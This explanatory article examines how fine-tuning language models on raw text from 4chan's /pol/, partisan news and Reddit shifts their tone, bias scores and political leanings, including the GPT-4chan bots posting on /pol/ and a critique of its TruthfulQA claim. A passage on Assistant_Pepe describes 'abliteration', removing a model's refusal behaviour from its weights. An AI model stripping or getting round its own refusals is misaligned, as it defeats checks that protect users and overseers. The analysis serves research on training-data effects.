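# How fine-tuning on raw domain text changes a language model's attitudes and persona

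## What a model learns from raw text, and how its attitudes are measured

Fine-tuning on raw domain text means further training an existing language model on writing from one source, such as a message board, a few newspapers or a batch of tweets. Such a body of text, collected with little or no selection for tone or opinion, is usually called a domain corpus. Engineers usually fine-tune on one to teach the model a subject or a style, but the model can also pick up the writers' tempers and opinions and express them when asked about other subjects.

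### Predicting the next token

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the probabilities. Training runs the function over real text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, without any label for whether a sentence is true or polite.

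Developers first train a model on an enormous mixed collection of text. The result is a base model, which only continues whatever text it receives. Most developers then train it to answer requests, which produces an instruct model, the kind used in chatbots. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's existing weights, and the same weights produce both forum posts and answers about tax law.

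The plainest kind of fine-tuning repeats the original procedure on new text. Its name is continued pretraining, or domain-adaptive pretraining, the term that Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, used for it. Training drives down a quantity called the loss:

L = − Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), summed over every token in the text.

The right token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The push is close to zero for a token with a high probability and close to its maximum for a token with a very low one. Training on raw text therefore changes the model most where the text differs from what the model would have written.

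Gururangan and colleagues worked with RoBERTa, an older model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. After one pass over 2.68 million biomedical papers, its average loss on such papers fell from 1.32 to 0.99. Loss converts to probability the same way for both kinds of model, so the typical probability RoBERTa gave the right word rose from about 27% to 37%.

Instruction tuning uses pairs of a request and a desired answer, and usually only the answer counts. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes this as a switch inside the same sum:

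The loss is L = − Σ m · log p(token | preceding tokens), where m is 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for all others.

The request is still part of the model's input, but the model is not trained to produce requests. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can make the model memorise prompts.

Computing the loss only on the answer is a convention. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, also counted the request, leaving out only the fixed template markers, and got better results in many settings, especially where requests were long and answers short. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on the request and the answer. Averaged over five benchmarks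 of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, the answer-only setting was never best, and full weight on every token was best in only one of fifteen combinations of model and dataset.

### One angry reply, trained on twice

Suppose a forum contains this reply: "Did you morons sleep through school? Water boils at 95 in Denver, not 100, because the air is thinner up there. Government schools, everybody. Shut them all down." The sentence about boiling water is correct (in degrees Celsius) and makes up fifteen of the reply's twenty-eight words.

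An editor might turn the reply into the question "At what temperature does water boil in Denver?" and the answer "About 95 °C, not 100 °C, because air pressure is lower at that altitude." Training on the two versions rewards the model for predicting different words.

| Words | Reply as plain text | Cleaned question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you morons sleep through school?" | count towards the loss | absent |
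| The boiling point and its cause | count | count, in neutral wording |
| "Government schools, everybody. Shut them all down." | count | absent |
| "At what temperature does water boil in Denver?" | absent | present, but do not count |

In the plain version, training raises the probability of "morons" after "Did you". An instruct model would have given that word almost no chance, so the insult changes the model about as much as anything else in the post, perhaps as much as the "95" that states the fact. Training also raises the probability that a remark about air pressure is followed by a jibe about government schools. And the model learns the boiling point just after an insult, a context in which few users will ask for it.

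In the cleaned version, every word that training rewards is part of the answer, and the answer follows a question a user might really ask. The answer is also brief, even-toned and impersonal, and training teaches that manner as surely as it would have taught the sneer in the uncleaned version.

Most of the protection comes from rewriting the answer, rather than from computing the loss only on the answer tokens. If the editor had pasted the angry reply unchanged into the answer slot, restricting the loss would have given no protection, because every insult would have counted toward it.

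### What a corpus can carry besides facts

The Denver reply has four separable traits. The first is its voice, which is clipped and sarcastic and addresses the reader as a fool. The second is toxicity, in the word "morons". The third is a political slant, a general lean against what government provides. The fourth is a stance on one question, whether state schools should close.

Tone, political slant and stance on a single issue can easily vary independently. A football forum can be full of swearing but contain no politics, and a policy journal can strongly favor one side while staying polite. A person's stance on one issue may also differ from their overall slant, since many people on the left hold one or two views associated with the right.

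Researchers therefore score the traits separately. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) gives Reddit comments one score for slant and separate scores for hostility, toxicity and anger. Of the 5.6 million comments scored for toxicity, half had scores of 0.003 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, while the mean was 0.173. A minority of comments therefore supplied most of the toxicity, and calling such a corpus "toxic" describes only that minority.

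Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified the political leaning of training documents and, separately, the stances in them. They found a strong correlation between the stances in the data and the models' behaviour, which was already present in most base models and persisted through later training. This makes it plausible that models learn opinions from raw text, though a correlation across existing models cannot establish it.

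### Imitation, leakage and the need for a control

If a model trained on the Denver forum continues a thread from that forum with insults, it is imitating text inside the domain. Training rewards this imitation, which is often the whole purpose of the fine-tuning. Leakage is the appearance of a trait on subjects the text did not cover. For example, the same model might call a user a moron for wanting help with a cover letter, or support lower taxes when nobody on the forum ever mentioned tax.

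A big message board covers nearly every subject, so a researcher may struggle to find one outside it. A small corpus on a narrow subject makes a cleaner test.

Even a clear change outside the domain does not show that the corpus's character caused it, because any fine-tuning disturbs a model. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruct versions on a personality questionnaire. The instruct versions scored about one and a half standard deviations higher on openness, half a deviation higher on agreeableness, and one deviation lower on neuroticism. If fine-tuning an instruct model on neutral text, such as railway timetables, undid some of the earlier assistant training, the model could become less agreeable and more neurotic.

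A control set separates the effect of the trait under study from the effect of training itself. The researcher trains a second copy of the same model on data that match the corpus in everything except that trait, using the same loss and the same number of tokens. S₀ is the starting score, S₁ the score after training on the corpus, and S₂ the score after training on the control set. Subtracting one change from the other cancels the effects of training common to both copies, so the effect of the trait is (S₁ − S₀) − (S₂ − S₀) = S₁ − S₂.

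Gururangan and colleagues ran this kind of check in 2020, but measured task performance rather than attitudes. RoBERTa's score on sorting citations in computer-science papers by intent rose from 63.0 to 75.4 after further training on computer-science text. A copy they trained on news instead reached 66.4, so 3.4 points of the 12.4-point gain may have come just from training on more text. Scores varied by several points between random restarts, so even the 3.4 is uncertain. On a test of spotting hyperpartisan news, training on irrelevant text lowered the score from 86.6 to 76.4.

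When measuring attitudes, the choice of control text determines what can explain a result. Polite rewrites of the same forum posts would isolate tone. Posts from a calmer forum on the same subject would keep the conversational register roughly the same, but opinions would vary along with tone. Encyclopedia articles would differ from the forum posts in nearly every respect, so it would be hard to tell which difference caused a gap between the two copies of the model.

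### The instruments

Toxicity classifiers are models trained on human-labelled comments to score how toxic a text is. The standard one for a decade was Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, which defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. A classifier scores only the wording of a single passage. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers on or using the service and listed its failures. Its scores did not account for who was speaking to whom. It failed to detect hatred that depends on background knowledge, and early on it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained it without notice. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number above the toxic threshold fell by 49%. Scores from before and after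 fine-tuning are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version. Nobody will be able to recheck old scores after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

Political questionnaires record which of a few fixed options a model picks. The most common, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions, each with four options from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It gives a score from −10 to +10 on a left-right economic axis and another on a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 items affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Going from one extreme to the other on an economic item shifts the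 score by 1.11 points on average, so two reversed answers could account for a two-point change. A score near the centre doesn't prove moderation, because in their design, which averages over different orders and labels for the options, a model that answers at random also scores near the centre. A model that agrees with everything can score closer to an edge. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) notes that scores also change with wording and option order. Individual answers are more informative about a model's stance on an issue than the total score is.

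Personality questionnaires measure how a model describes itself. In the Big Five Inventory, for instance, the model rates statements about itself, and its ratings give scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These scores predict very little about the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues compared them with behaviour in tasks such as a gambling game and a test of whether the model gives in to the user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between trait and task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in humans, when chance alone would give 50%.

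Self-reports may predict behaviour poorly partly because they ask about such broad traits. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) instead asked models about the specific behaviour, in the same conversation as the task. The answers correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 on three of the four tasks, about the human level, while correlations for Big Five scores stayed near zero under the same conditions. When the
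 questions and task were in separate conversations, the link held for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. So if a fine-tuned model rates itself as less agreeable, its self-description has changed, but whether it treats users any worse has to be measured separately.

Bias benchmarks measure whether a model prefers stereotyped answers about social groups. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes CrowS-Pairs as 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each sentence in a pair. Each BBQ question has three possible answers: one fits a stereotype, one goes against it and one is "unknown". *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) explains that each question comes once with an ambiguous context and once with enough information to settle the answer.

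Results depend heavily on the format. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, all of the company Enkrypt AI, gave seven models seven kinds of task. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose between groups for a role or a resource, it refused 22.9% of the time and picked the stereotyped option in every case it did answer. On sentence completion it almost never refused, and the stereotyped share fell to 57%. (The paper's summary has models resisting stereotypes when the test is obvious; for this model, once it answers, the figures run the other way.)

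The last instrument is an LLM judge, another language model that receives an answer and a written standard, such as "rate the hostility of this reply from 1 to 10", and returns a score. It can measure voice and open-ended opinions, which the other tools mostly miss, and it costs far less than human readers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites over 80% agreement between strong judges and human preferences on general chat, and a known tendency of judges to favour their own writing.

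A judge's scores can be repeatable without being reliable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two locally run judges with nine human raters on 300 answers. The humans agreed with each other almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967, so noise in their ratings is unlikely to explain a judge's disagreement with them.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by the independent researcher Contreras (2026), compares how people and a panel of three judges rated the behavior of 25 models. The two sets of ratings correlated moderately, at 0.51 on average. The judges' ratings of wordiness followed length closely, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. On a factor for being responsive and engaging, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated much more strongly with the judges'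 ratings (0.53) than with the human ratings (0.18), though with only 25 models that gap is suggestive at best.

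## Models trained on 4chan: GPT-4chan and its successors

4chan is an anonymous message board whose politics section, /pol/ (short for "Politically Incorrect"), has a reputation for racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories. Hobbyists have trained language models on 4chan posts since 2022. If raw text can change a model's manner and opinions, the change should be easy to see in these models. It is easy to see in their writing, but it has been much harder to measure. The best-known claim about these models, that training on 4chan makes a model more truthful, is based on a misread benchmark.

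### The board and its archive

Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, published the archive used to train two of the models, GPT-4chan and Yotsuba. It holds 134.5 million posts in about 3.4 million threads, from June 2016 to November 2019. 4chan deletes a thread about a week after it drops off the board, so the researchers' software checked the list of active threads every five minutes and saved each thread after it closed. The software saved the text but not the images, which later made some bots recognizable.

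Posters need no account, and volunteer moderators remove little. Traffic follows the news. The board averaged about 112,300 posts a day but reached 390,000 on the day of the 2016 US presidential election. About half the posts came from the United States, judging by the flags 4chan assigns from a poster's internet address. A model trained on this archive therefore learns its opinions mostly from arguments about American politics in the first Trump years.

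The researchers also ran every post through Perspective API, and only 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity on a scale of 0 to 1. The classifier probably undercounts toxic posts, because much of the board's hostility is in coded language. For example, "goy" is a somewhat derogatory Jewish word for a non-Jew, but /pol/ users use it mainly in conspiracy theories about Jews secretly controlling others.

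### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, released GPT-4chan in June 2022. According to the model's documentation, ykilcher's *GPT-4chan*, he started from GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, and trained it on the archive for one epoch, or a single pass. He did not select posts for tone or add questions and answers. The model's stated purpose was to reproduce text with the same distribution as the training data, which is what continued pretraining trains a model to do.

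He also suggested using the model as a detector of toxic text. The idea is to compute the probability of a passage under both models and compare them:

score = log p(text | GPT-4chan) − log p(text | GPT-J)

A positive score means that training on /pol/ made the passage more likely. Kilcher called his first results promising. But anything typical of the board would raise the score, including its voice as well as its toxicity, so a harmless joke in the board's slang could score as high as a slur.

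Kilcher put the model on a public website, and people who tried it posted the results in ykilcher's Reddit thread, *This is the worst AI ever*. One person typed "hi" and got a rant about illegal immigrants and Black Americans, with slurs, while another typed the same word and got a post about going to an anti-immigration protest in a mask. "Hello" produced a self-introduction from a proud white nationalist. But a prompt about the meaning of life produced a paragraph of encouraging advice about happiness and learning from setbacks, with one swear word. A commenter attributed this to GPT-J's earlier training, which was still in the weights.

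These are anecdotes, and people tend to post the outputs that amuse or shock them. They are also weaker evidence of leakage than they look. The outputs that users pasted are laid out like a /pol/ thread, with post numbers, so the model was probably continuing a thread that opened with "hi". Such a thread may well turn to immigrants on /pol/, so the model would have been imitating text within its training domain. GPT-J also had no assistant persona to overwrite, so the training shifted a text predictor from general web text to /pol/ posts.

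Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, an article for *Fortune*, reports that ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything on the board. Kilcher said the model had captured the board's "mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever".

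Many users thought the bots' posts were written by a human, and some suspected a government agent or a whole team. Blank posts eventually exposed the bots. Real users often post a picture without words, and these posts appear blank in an archive without images, so the model had learned to write blank posts. It copied this flaw in the data collection as readily as it copied the insults. Passing for human on /pol/ is fairly easy, because posts there are short and many of them make little sense.

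Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, quickly accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their consent. Kilcher called it a prank and asked his critics for a concrete example of harm. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, first restricted access to it and then removed it. By then, users had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, according to Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (The Gradient, 2022). Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning the deployment.

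### Was it more truthful?

Kilcher ran GPT-4chan through a standard set of tests, and it scored higher than GPT-J and the larger GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA benchmark. In his video he said that "fine-tuning on 4chan officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". He was partly mocking the benchmark, but he repeated the claim seriously when defending the release, and it is still in the model's documentation.

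*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) consists of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The researchers call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the model gives because people often write it. Better prediction of human text makes such answers more likely. To make the test difficult, the researchers tried draft questions on GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380.

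As a result, the 2021 models did very badly, and bigger ones generally did worse. Most scored below random guessing on the multiple-choice version. In the GPT-Neo/J family, which includes GPT-4chan's base model, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 12% lower than the 125-million-parameter one.

Kilcher's claim is based on GPT-4chan's score of 0.225 on MC1, a multiple-choice format in TruthfulQA. Each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the model scores a point if it gives the true answer the highest probability. One of TruthfulQA's authors pointed out in an online discussion that random guessing scores 0.226. The difference between the two scores is less than one question out of 817. The author also noted that a recent Anthropic model had scored 0.31.

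How can a model improve by becoming more ignorant? Suppose a model firmly prefers the true answer on a share *k* of the questions, firmly prefers the misconception on a share *m*, and has no real preference on the rest, where it is right as often as a guesser. Then:

MC1 score = k + (1 − k − m) × 0.226

Take a model with k = 0.10 and m = 0.40. It scores 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.226 = 0.213. Now erase everything it has learned about these questions, so that k and m both fall to zero. The score rises to 0.226. The model has lost every true answer it knew and gained a point, because it has lost four times as many false ones. (The shares are invented for illustration.)

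Kurenkov suggested in The Gradient that fine-tuning on a smaller dataset probably made GPT-J forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. He predicted that training it on random strings would raise the score even further. He did not report testing this, but it would be the right kind of control.

Forgetting can raise a model's score only to the level of guessing, and GPT-4chan's score is almost exactly at that level. This fits the forgetting explanation well but doesn't prove it, because a model that had learned some new truths and some new falsehoods from /pol/ could also score 0.225. Lin and colleagues made a set of control questions that would help distinguish these explanations. They changed one to three words of each original question to turn it into plain trivia or common sense, and bigger models do better on these controls. If GPT-4chan had simply forgotten things, its score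 on the controls should have dropped while its score on the misconceptions rose.

Sampling error is a further problem. With 817 questions, a score near 0.225 has a standard error of about 0.015, so scores from roughly 0.20 to 0.25 are hard to distinguish from guessing. Kilcher's table marks a difference as significant when it exceeds the standard errors, which is a looser threshold than the usual one of about two standard errors.

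GPT-4chan also did better than GPT-J on truthfulness when it had to write out its answers, but this score depends on how truthfulness is defined. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" passes, as does a true remark about something else. They therefore recommend scoring informativeness as well. Their best GPT-3 setup was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A model that replies to a health question by changing the subject can do well on truthfulness alone, and changing the subject is common on /pol/.

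Kilcher has said that he wanted to expose a flaw in the benchmark. If so, he was partly right, because TruthfulQA scores in 2022 did not distinguish a truthful model from a confused one when both scored near chance. That flaw is a reason to disregard the model's score, but it doesn't support the idea that /pol/ taught the model any truths.

### Yotsuba: the same board, a stronger model

*Yotsuba*, documentation from a group called frzr-labs, describes a later experiment that continued pretraining a newer model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on more than 2 million /pol/ threads from a cleaned version of the same archive. This time, the model's TruthfulQA score fell.

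| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.25 | 72.44 | −1.8 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 79.83 | 75.89 | −3.9 |
| Minerva Math (harder mathematics) | 36.30 | 27.78 | −8.5 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 56.33 | 48.54 | −7.8 |
| BBQ (share of correct answers) | 49.32 | 47.49 | −1.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs (share of stereotyped choices) | 66.49 | 68.87 | +2.4 |
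| Ethics (everyday moral judgements) | 63.45 | 64.68 | +1.2 |

MC2 scores the same questions differently. It is the share of probability that the model gives to the true reference answers, out of the total it gives to all the true and false ones. Qwen scored 56%, and Yotsuba scored 49%.

frzr-labs infers that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at picking out facts, and contrasts this with Kilcher's result. That may be right, but the rest of the results give reason for doubt. Of the eleven tests of general ability, mathematics and science, ten went down, by an average of about three points across all eleven. The largest fall was in mathematics, and it is hard to blame that on conspiracy theories. Training on millions of forum posts seems to have worn away some of what the model knew, on many subjects at once.

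Forgetting could even account for both models. GPT-J began with more misconceptions than truths on these questions, so losing some of each raised its score. Qwen began with more truths. In the formula above, a model with k = 0.50 and m = 0.20 scores 0.568. Take away a fifth of both and it scores 0.499, a drop of seven points with no new falsehood learned. (This is MC1 arithmetic with invented shares, so its closeness to Yotsuba's figures means little. The direction is what matters.)

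Yotsuba may instead have learned false claims from /pol/. The total TruthfulQA score can't distinguish this from general forgetting, but a breakdown by subject could. TruthfulQA has 38 categories, including conspiracies, law and health. General forgetting should lower the score across most of them, while false claims learned from /pol/ should lower it mainly in conspiracies and politics.

frzr-labs produced all these figures itself. It tested the original and fine-tuned models with the same software version, which makes the before-and-after comparison fairer than a comparison with Qwen's published scores. But it did not train a second copy of the original model on other text. It grants access to the model case by case, and only to researchers, institutions and safety teams it can verify, so few outsiders will be able to repeat the tests.

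### What the bias scores leave out

Yotsuba's scores on the two standard bias benchmarks in that table moved surprisingly little, by about two points each, even though its training data includes some of the most bigoted writing on the public internet. But frzr-labs reports that the model consistently reproduces the board's tone, slang, topics and formatting, including "greentext", in which users tell a story or mock a post in short lines that begin with an arrow.

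Before it was fine-tuned on /pol/ threads, Qwen already preferred the stereotyped sentence in 66% of the CrowS-Pairs items. An unbiased model would score 50%. The rise to 69% after fine-tuning may not mean much. On the original set of 1,508 pairs, it amounts to about 36 pairs, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

The larger problem is that the tests don't measure what the model writes on its own. CrowS-Pairs only compares the probabilities of two prewritten sentences. Suppose that training on /pol/ makes both sentences much less likely by the same factor, because they are tidier than the board's usual posts, and makes a sentence with a slur much more likely. The result for the pair would stay the same, because the test doesn't include the sentence with the slur.

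BBQ has a similar limit, since the model picks from three prepared answers. The table also gives only plain accuracy, which fell from 49% to 47%. A wrong answer lowers accuracy by the same amount whether it follows a stereotype or goes against it, so the drop doesn't show whether the model became more prejudiced or just a little worse at reading the question.

The ethics score rose slightly. A model can apparently judge everyday conduct about as well as it did before fine-tuning and still write like a /pol/ user when it continues a thread. Predicting how a hateful person would write is a different task from judging whether behaviour is acceptable, and training on raw text rewards only the prediction.

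A better test would give Qwen and Yotsuba the same few hundred ordinary requests, about cover letters, recipes or a leaking tap, and score their written replies for hostility with a classifier and an LLM judge. It would also provide evidence about leakage, which none of the published numbers do. The prompts would need some care, because Yotsuba can write in a marked-up thread format, and a request formatted as an opening post would encourage a board-style reply where plain text might not.

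Many /pol/ threads start from a picture that is missing from the training data, and the replies make little sense without it. frzr-labs kept these threads to preserve the size of the corpus and suspects that they are a strong source of the model's incoherent moments. Some of what readers take for the board's craziness may therefore come from the missing images.

### Assistant_Pepe and the claim that 4chan data helps

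In 2026 a hobbyist known as SicariusSicariiStuff claimed that 4chan data had raised a model's general ability, the opposite of what frzr-labs had claimed. The models, named Assistant_Pepe after a cartoon frog popular on 4chan, come in several sizes. The news site AI-Radar reported that the 8-billion-weight version had outperformed its base, a Nemotron model from NVIDIA, and that its "political alignment" had also changed. AI-Radar's *The Unexpected Experiment* adds that the 70-billion-weight version also beat its base, a kind of result the author called "quite rare".

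The larger model's documentation, *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (SicariusSicariiStuff, 2026), cites results from UGI, an outside leaderboard that rates models on intelligence and on how little they refuse. Assistant_Pepe scored 35.25 on UGI's intelligence measure, against 30.87 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model from the same family as its base. It also ranked first overall among models of its size. Because a third party ran these tests, the results are somewhat stronger evidence than Yotsuba's figures.

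The 4chan data is only one possible explanation for the gain of more than four points. The author's stated aim was to maximise "helpfulness + shitposting" while reducing positivity, and the finished model answers requests, writes code and follows instructions. Threads alone are unlikely to teach that combination, so the training data was presumably a mixture, any part of which could have produced the gain. Yotsuba is a useful comparison because it was trained only on text from the board, and almost all of its scores fell.

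The author trained several versions of the 70B model and released the one that seemed most interesting. Picking the best of several versions tends to inflate the result, even when the choice is based on impressions rather than leaderboard scores. An earlier 70B model by the same author, Negative_LLAMA_70B, had the top score for its size in January 2025, so the author may simply be good at fine-tuning models for this leaderboard.

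Featherless, a company that hosts models, lists the base of the 8B version as UltraLong-1M-Instruct_Abliterated (*Assistant_Pepe_8B*, 2026). To "abliterate" a model is to find the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests and remove it from the weights. The finished model therefore differs from NVIDIA's original both in the removal of refusals and in the training on 4chan and whatever else was in the mix. If the original refused or hedged on some test questions, abliteration alone could have raised the score.

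Abliteration, the edit that removes a model's refusals, could also account for some of the change in politics. A model that avoids contentious statements may score near the centre of a political questionnaire, and its score could shift once the edit leads it to give opinions it previously withheld, even before any training on 4chan posts. Testing the abliterated base before fine-tuning would show how much of the shift came from the edit.

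SicariusSicariiStuff is most struck by the 70B model's answers to two trick questions: how a man without limbs washes his hands, and whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model got both right on the first try, which SicariusSicariiStuff took as a sign of lateral thinking that the training data could not have supplied. Two questions are very little evidence. According to the documentation, a 32B version trained on the same data but from a Qwen base never got both right, so if the data brought out the ability, it did so in only one of the two models.

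Testing the claim requires a control set with the same mixture, but with the 4chan part replaced by threads from a milder forum. There is little other evidence for the claim. The Decoder reported a finding that some 4chan text in original pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify, but this concerns toxicity, not general ability.

### Taking out the politics, or the abuse

/pol/ is one of about seventy boards on 4chan, and a model trained on the others might show how much of the familiar voice belongs to the site as a whole. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, a developer called v2ray announced two models trained on posts from boards other than /pol/, mostly from 2023. One has 8 billion weights and is based on Llama 3.1, and the other has 24 billion and is based on Mistral Small. v2ray's reasons for making them were that 4chan has coherent replies and good topics, that an imitation of it is fun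 to talk to, and that probing the outputs is a way to study the posts.

This is a limited comparison for GPT-4chan because the base models, the years and the boards all differ, and v2ray's announcement includes no test scores. It would otherwise be useful, since the slang and the reply format remain while most of the political argument is gone.

Another developer, wassname, made a chatbot, *GPT4chan-8B-sft-ultrachat*, by training Llama 3.1 8B on v2ray's data combined with a filtered version of UltraChat, a large set of assistant-style conversations. In one of the two exchanges shown in the documentation, the user asks the model to continue a "based" Fibonacci sequence in which board slang such as "kek" (roughly, "lol") replaces some of the numbers. The model replies as if to the opening post of a thread and does not continue the sequence. It quotes the request back piece by piece in greentext,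 asks what it is supposed to mean, and then repeats its questions in a loop.

The slang in that request makes it a poor test of leakage, because the user had already set the tone. The other exchange is a better test because the user writes in ordinary, if grandiose, English, asking how the model would arrange all the matter it could ever reach, including human and digital minds. The model again replies as if to an opening post. It dismisses the question as meaningless, says it is going to bed, and ends by repeating "I love you" many times.

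The board's format turned up in a chat about something else, despite the polite conversations in the training mix. Little of the hostility came with it. The tone is dismissive and then, bizarrely, affectionate. Two samples that a developer picked for display can't establish how often the format or the hostility appears, but they suggest that a way of replying can carry over without much of the abuse that usually accompanies it.

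In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to the same question, keeping the /pol/ text but removing the abuse. They had a language model rewrite pairs of messages from the board. They define the goal as making each text meet a criterion, in this case being free of toxicity, while changing it as little as possible. The model should remove a slur but leave a claim about the election or the boiling point of water unchanged.

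They then trained a model on the rewritten pairs. It learned facts from the posts, and its answers passed for human 31% of the time, against about 4% before. The cleaning therefore kept much of what makes forum writing sound human. The polite versions could also serve as a control set for the original messages, to isolate the effect of tone. In the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third of the computation of a full training run on it, though the cleaned text can be reused for many later models.

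## Partisan news and Reddit: models trained on left and right sources

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained separate models on left-leaning and right-leaning sources. Researchers still cite their results as evidence that a model picks up the politics of its training text. The experiment was better controlled than the work on 4chan models, none of which came with a matched copy trained on other text. It also used milder text, whereas the 4chan board's abuse is hard to separate from its politics.

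### Six corpora and two small models

Feng and colleagues built six corpora of roughly equal size. Three contain news articles, which they sorted into left, centre and right using ratings from AllSides, a company that assesses the political lean of news outlets. The other three contain Reddit posts from left-leaning forums, right-leaning forums and, as the centre, forums that aren't about politics. Each Reddit corpus has about 800,000 to 950,000 posts, averaging 35 to 50 tokens. The researchers used a classifier to remove hateful passages, to see whether text without open abuse can still bias a model.

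The non-political Reddit posts are the closest the experiment has to a neutral control. The left and right corpora also act as controls for each other.

The models were RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words, and GPT-2, an early text generator. Both are tiny by current standards (this version of RoBERTa has about 125 million weights) and cannot sensibly fill in a questionnaire, so the researchers adapted the Political Compass Test to each. They showed RoBERTa each proposition followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the total probability of words like "agree" and "support" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". A gap of more than 0.3 counted as a strong opinion. GPT-2 wrote a free response to each proposition, and a separate model classified it as agreement or disagreement. Three people checked 110 of these responses and found a clear stance in 80, and the classifier was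 right about 97% of those.

### How far the scores moved

The models generally shifted towards the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small.

A six-point shift on the social axis is unlikely to be noise. In the scoring that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, switching from one extreme answer to the other on a social item moves the score by only 0.47 points on average. To shift six points, RoBERTa would have had to completely reverse its answers to about thirteen of the 43 social items, or partially change its answers to more of them.

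The average changes are less convincing. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Feng and colleagues suggest that news covers economics more, while political arguments on social media are more often about the culture wars. But completely reversing the answer to one typical economic item would change the score by more than 0.90 points. And 1.60 can't be the average size of the three Reddit shifts on the social axis, because the six-point shift alone would bring that average to 2.0. Shifts in opposite directions probably cancelled out, in which case the average would understate the effect of a source that moved models strongly in both directions.

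The researchers also split each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. In most cases the later text moved models further from the centre. The researchers attribute this to growing polarisation. However, the left-leaning Reddit corpus has about 558,000 posts from after that date and only 238,000 from before it, so the later model also had more than twice as much text to learn from. Quantity may not matter much, though, because when the researchers trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and with more passes over it, its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score never approached either extreme.

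### Which groups and which outlets

Feng and colleagues then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. On one of two hate-speech datasets, the five models' overall accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%. Misinformation detection varied more, from 86.0% for the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts to 88.8% for the original.

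The scores for hate speech against particular groups differed more than the overall scores did.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
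| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

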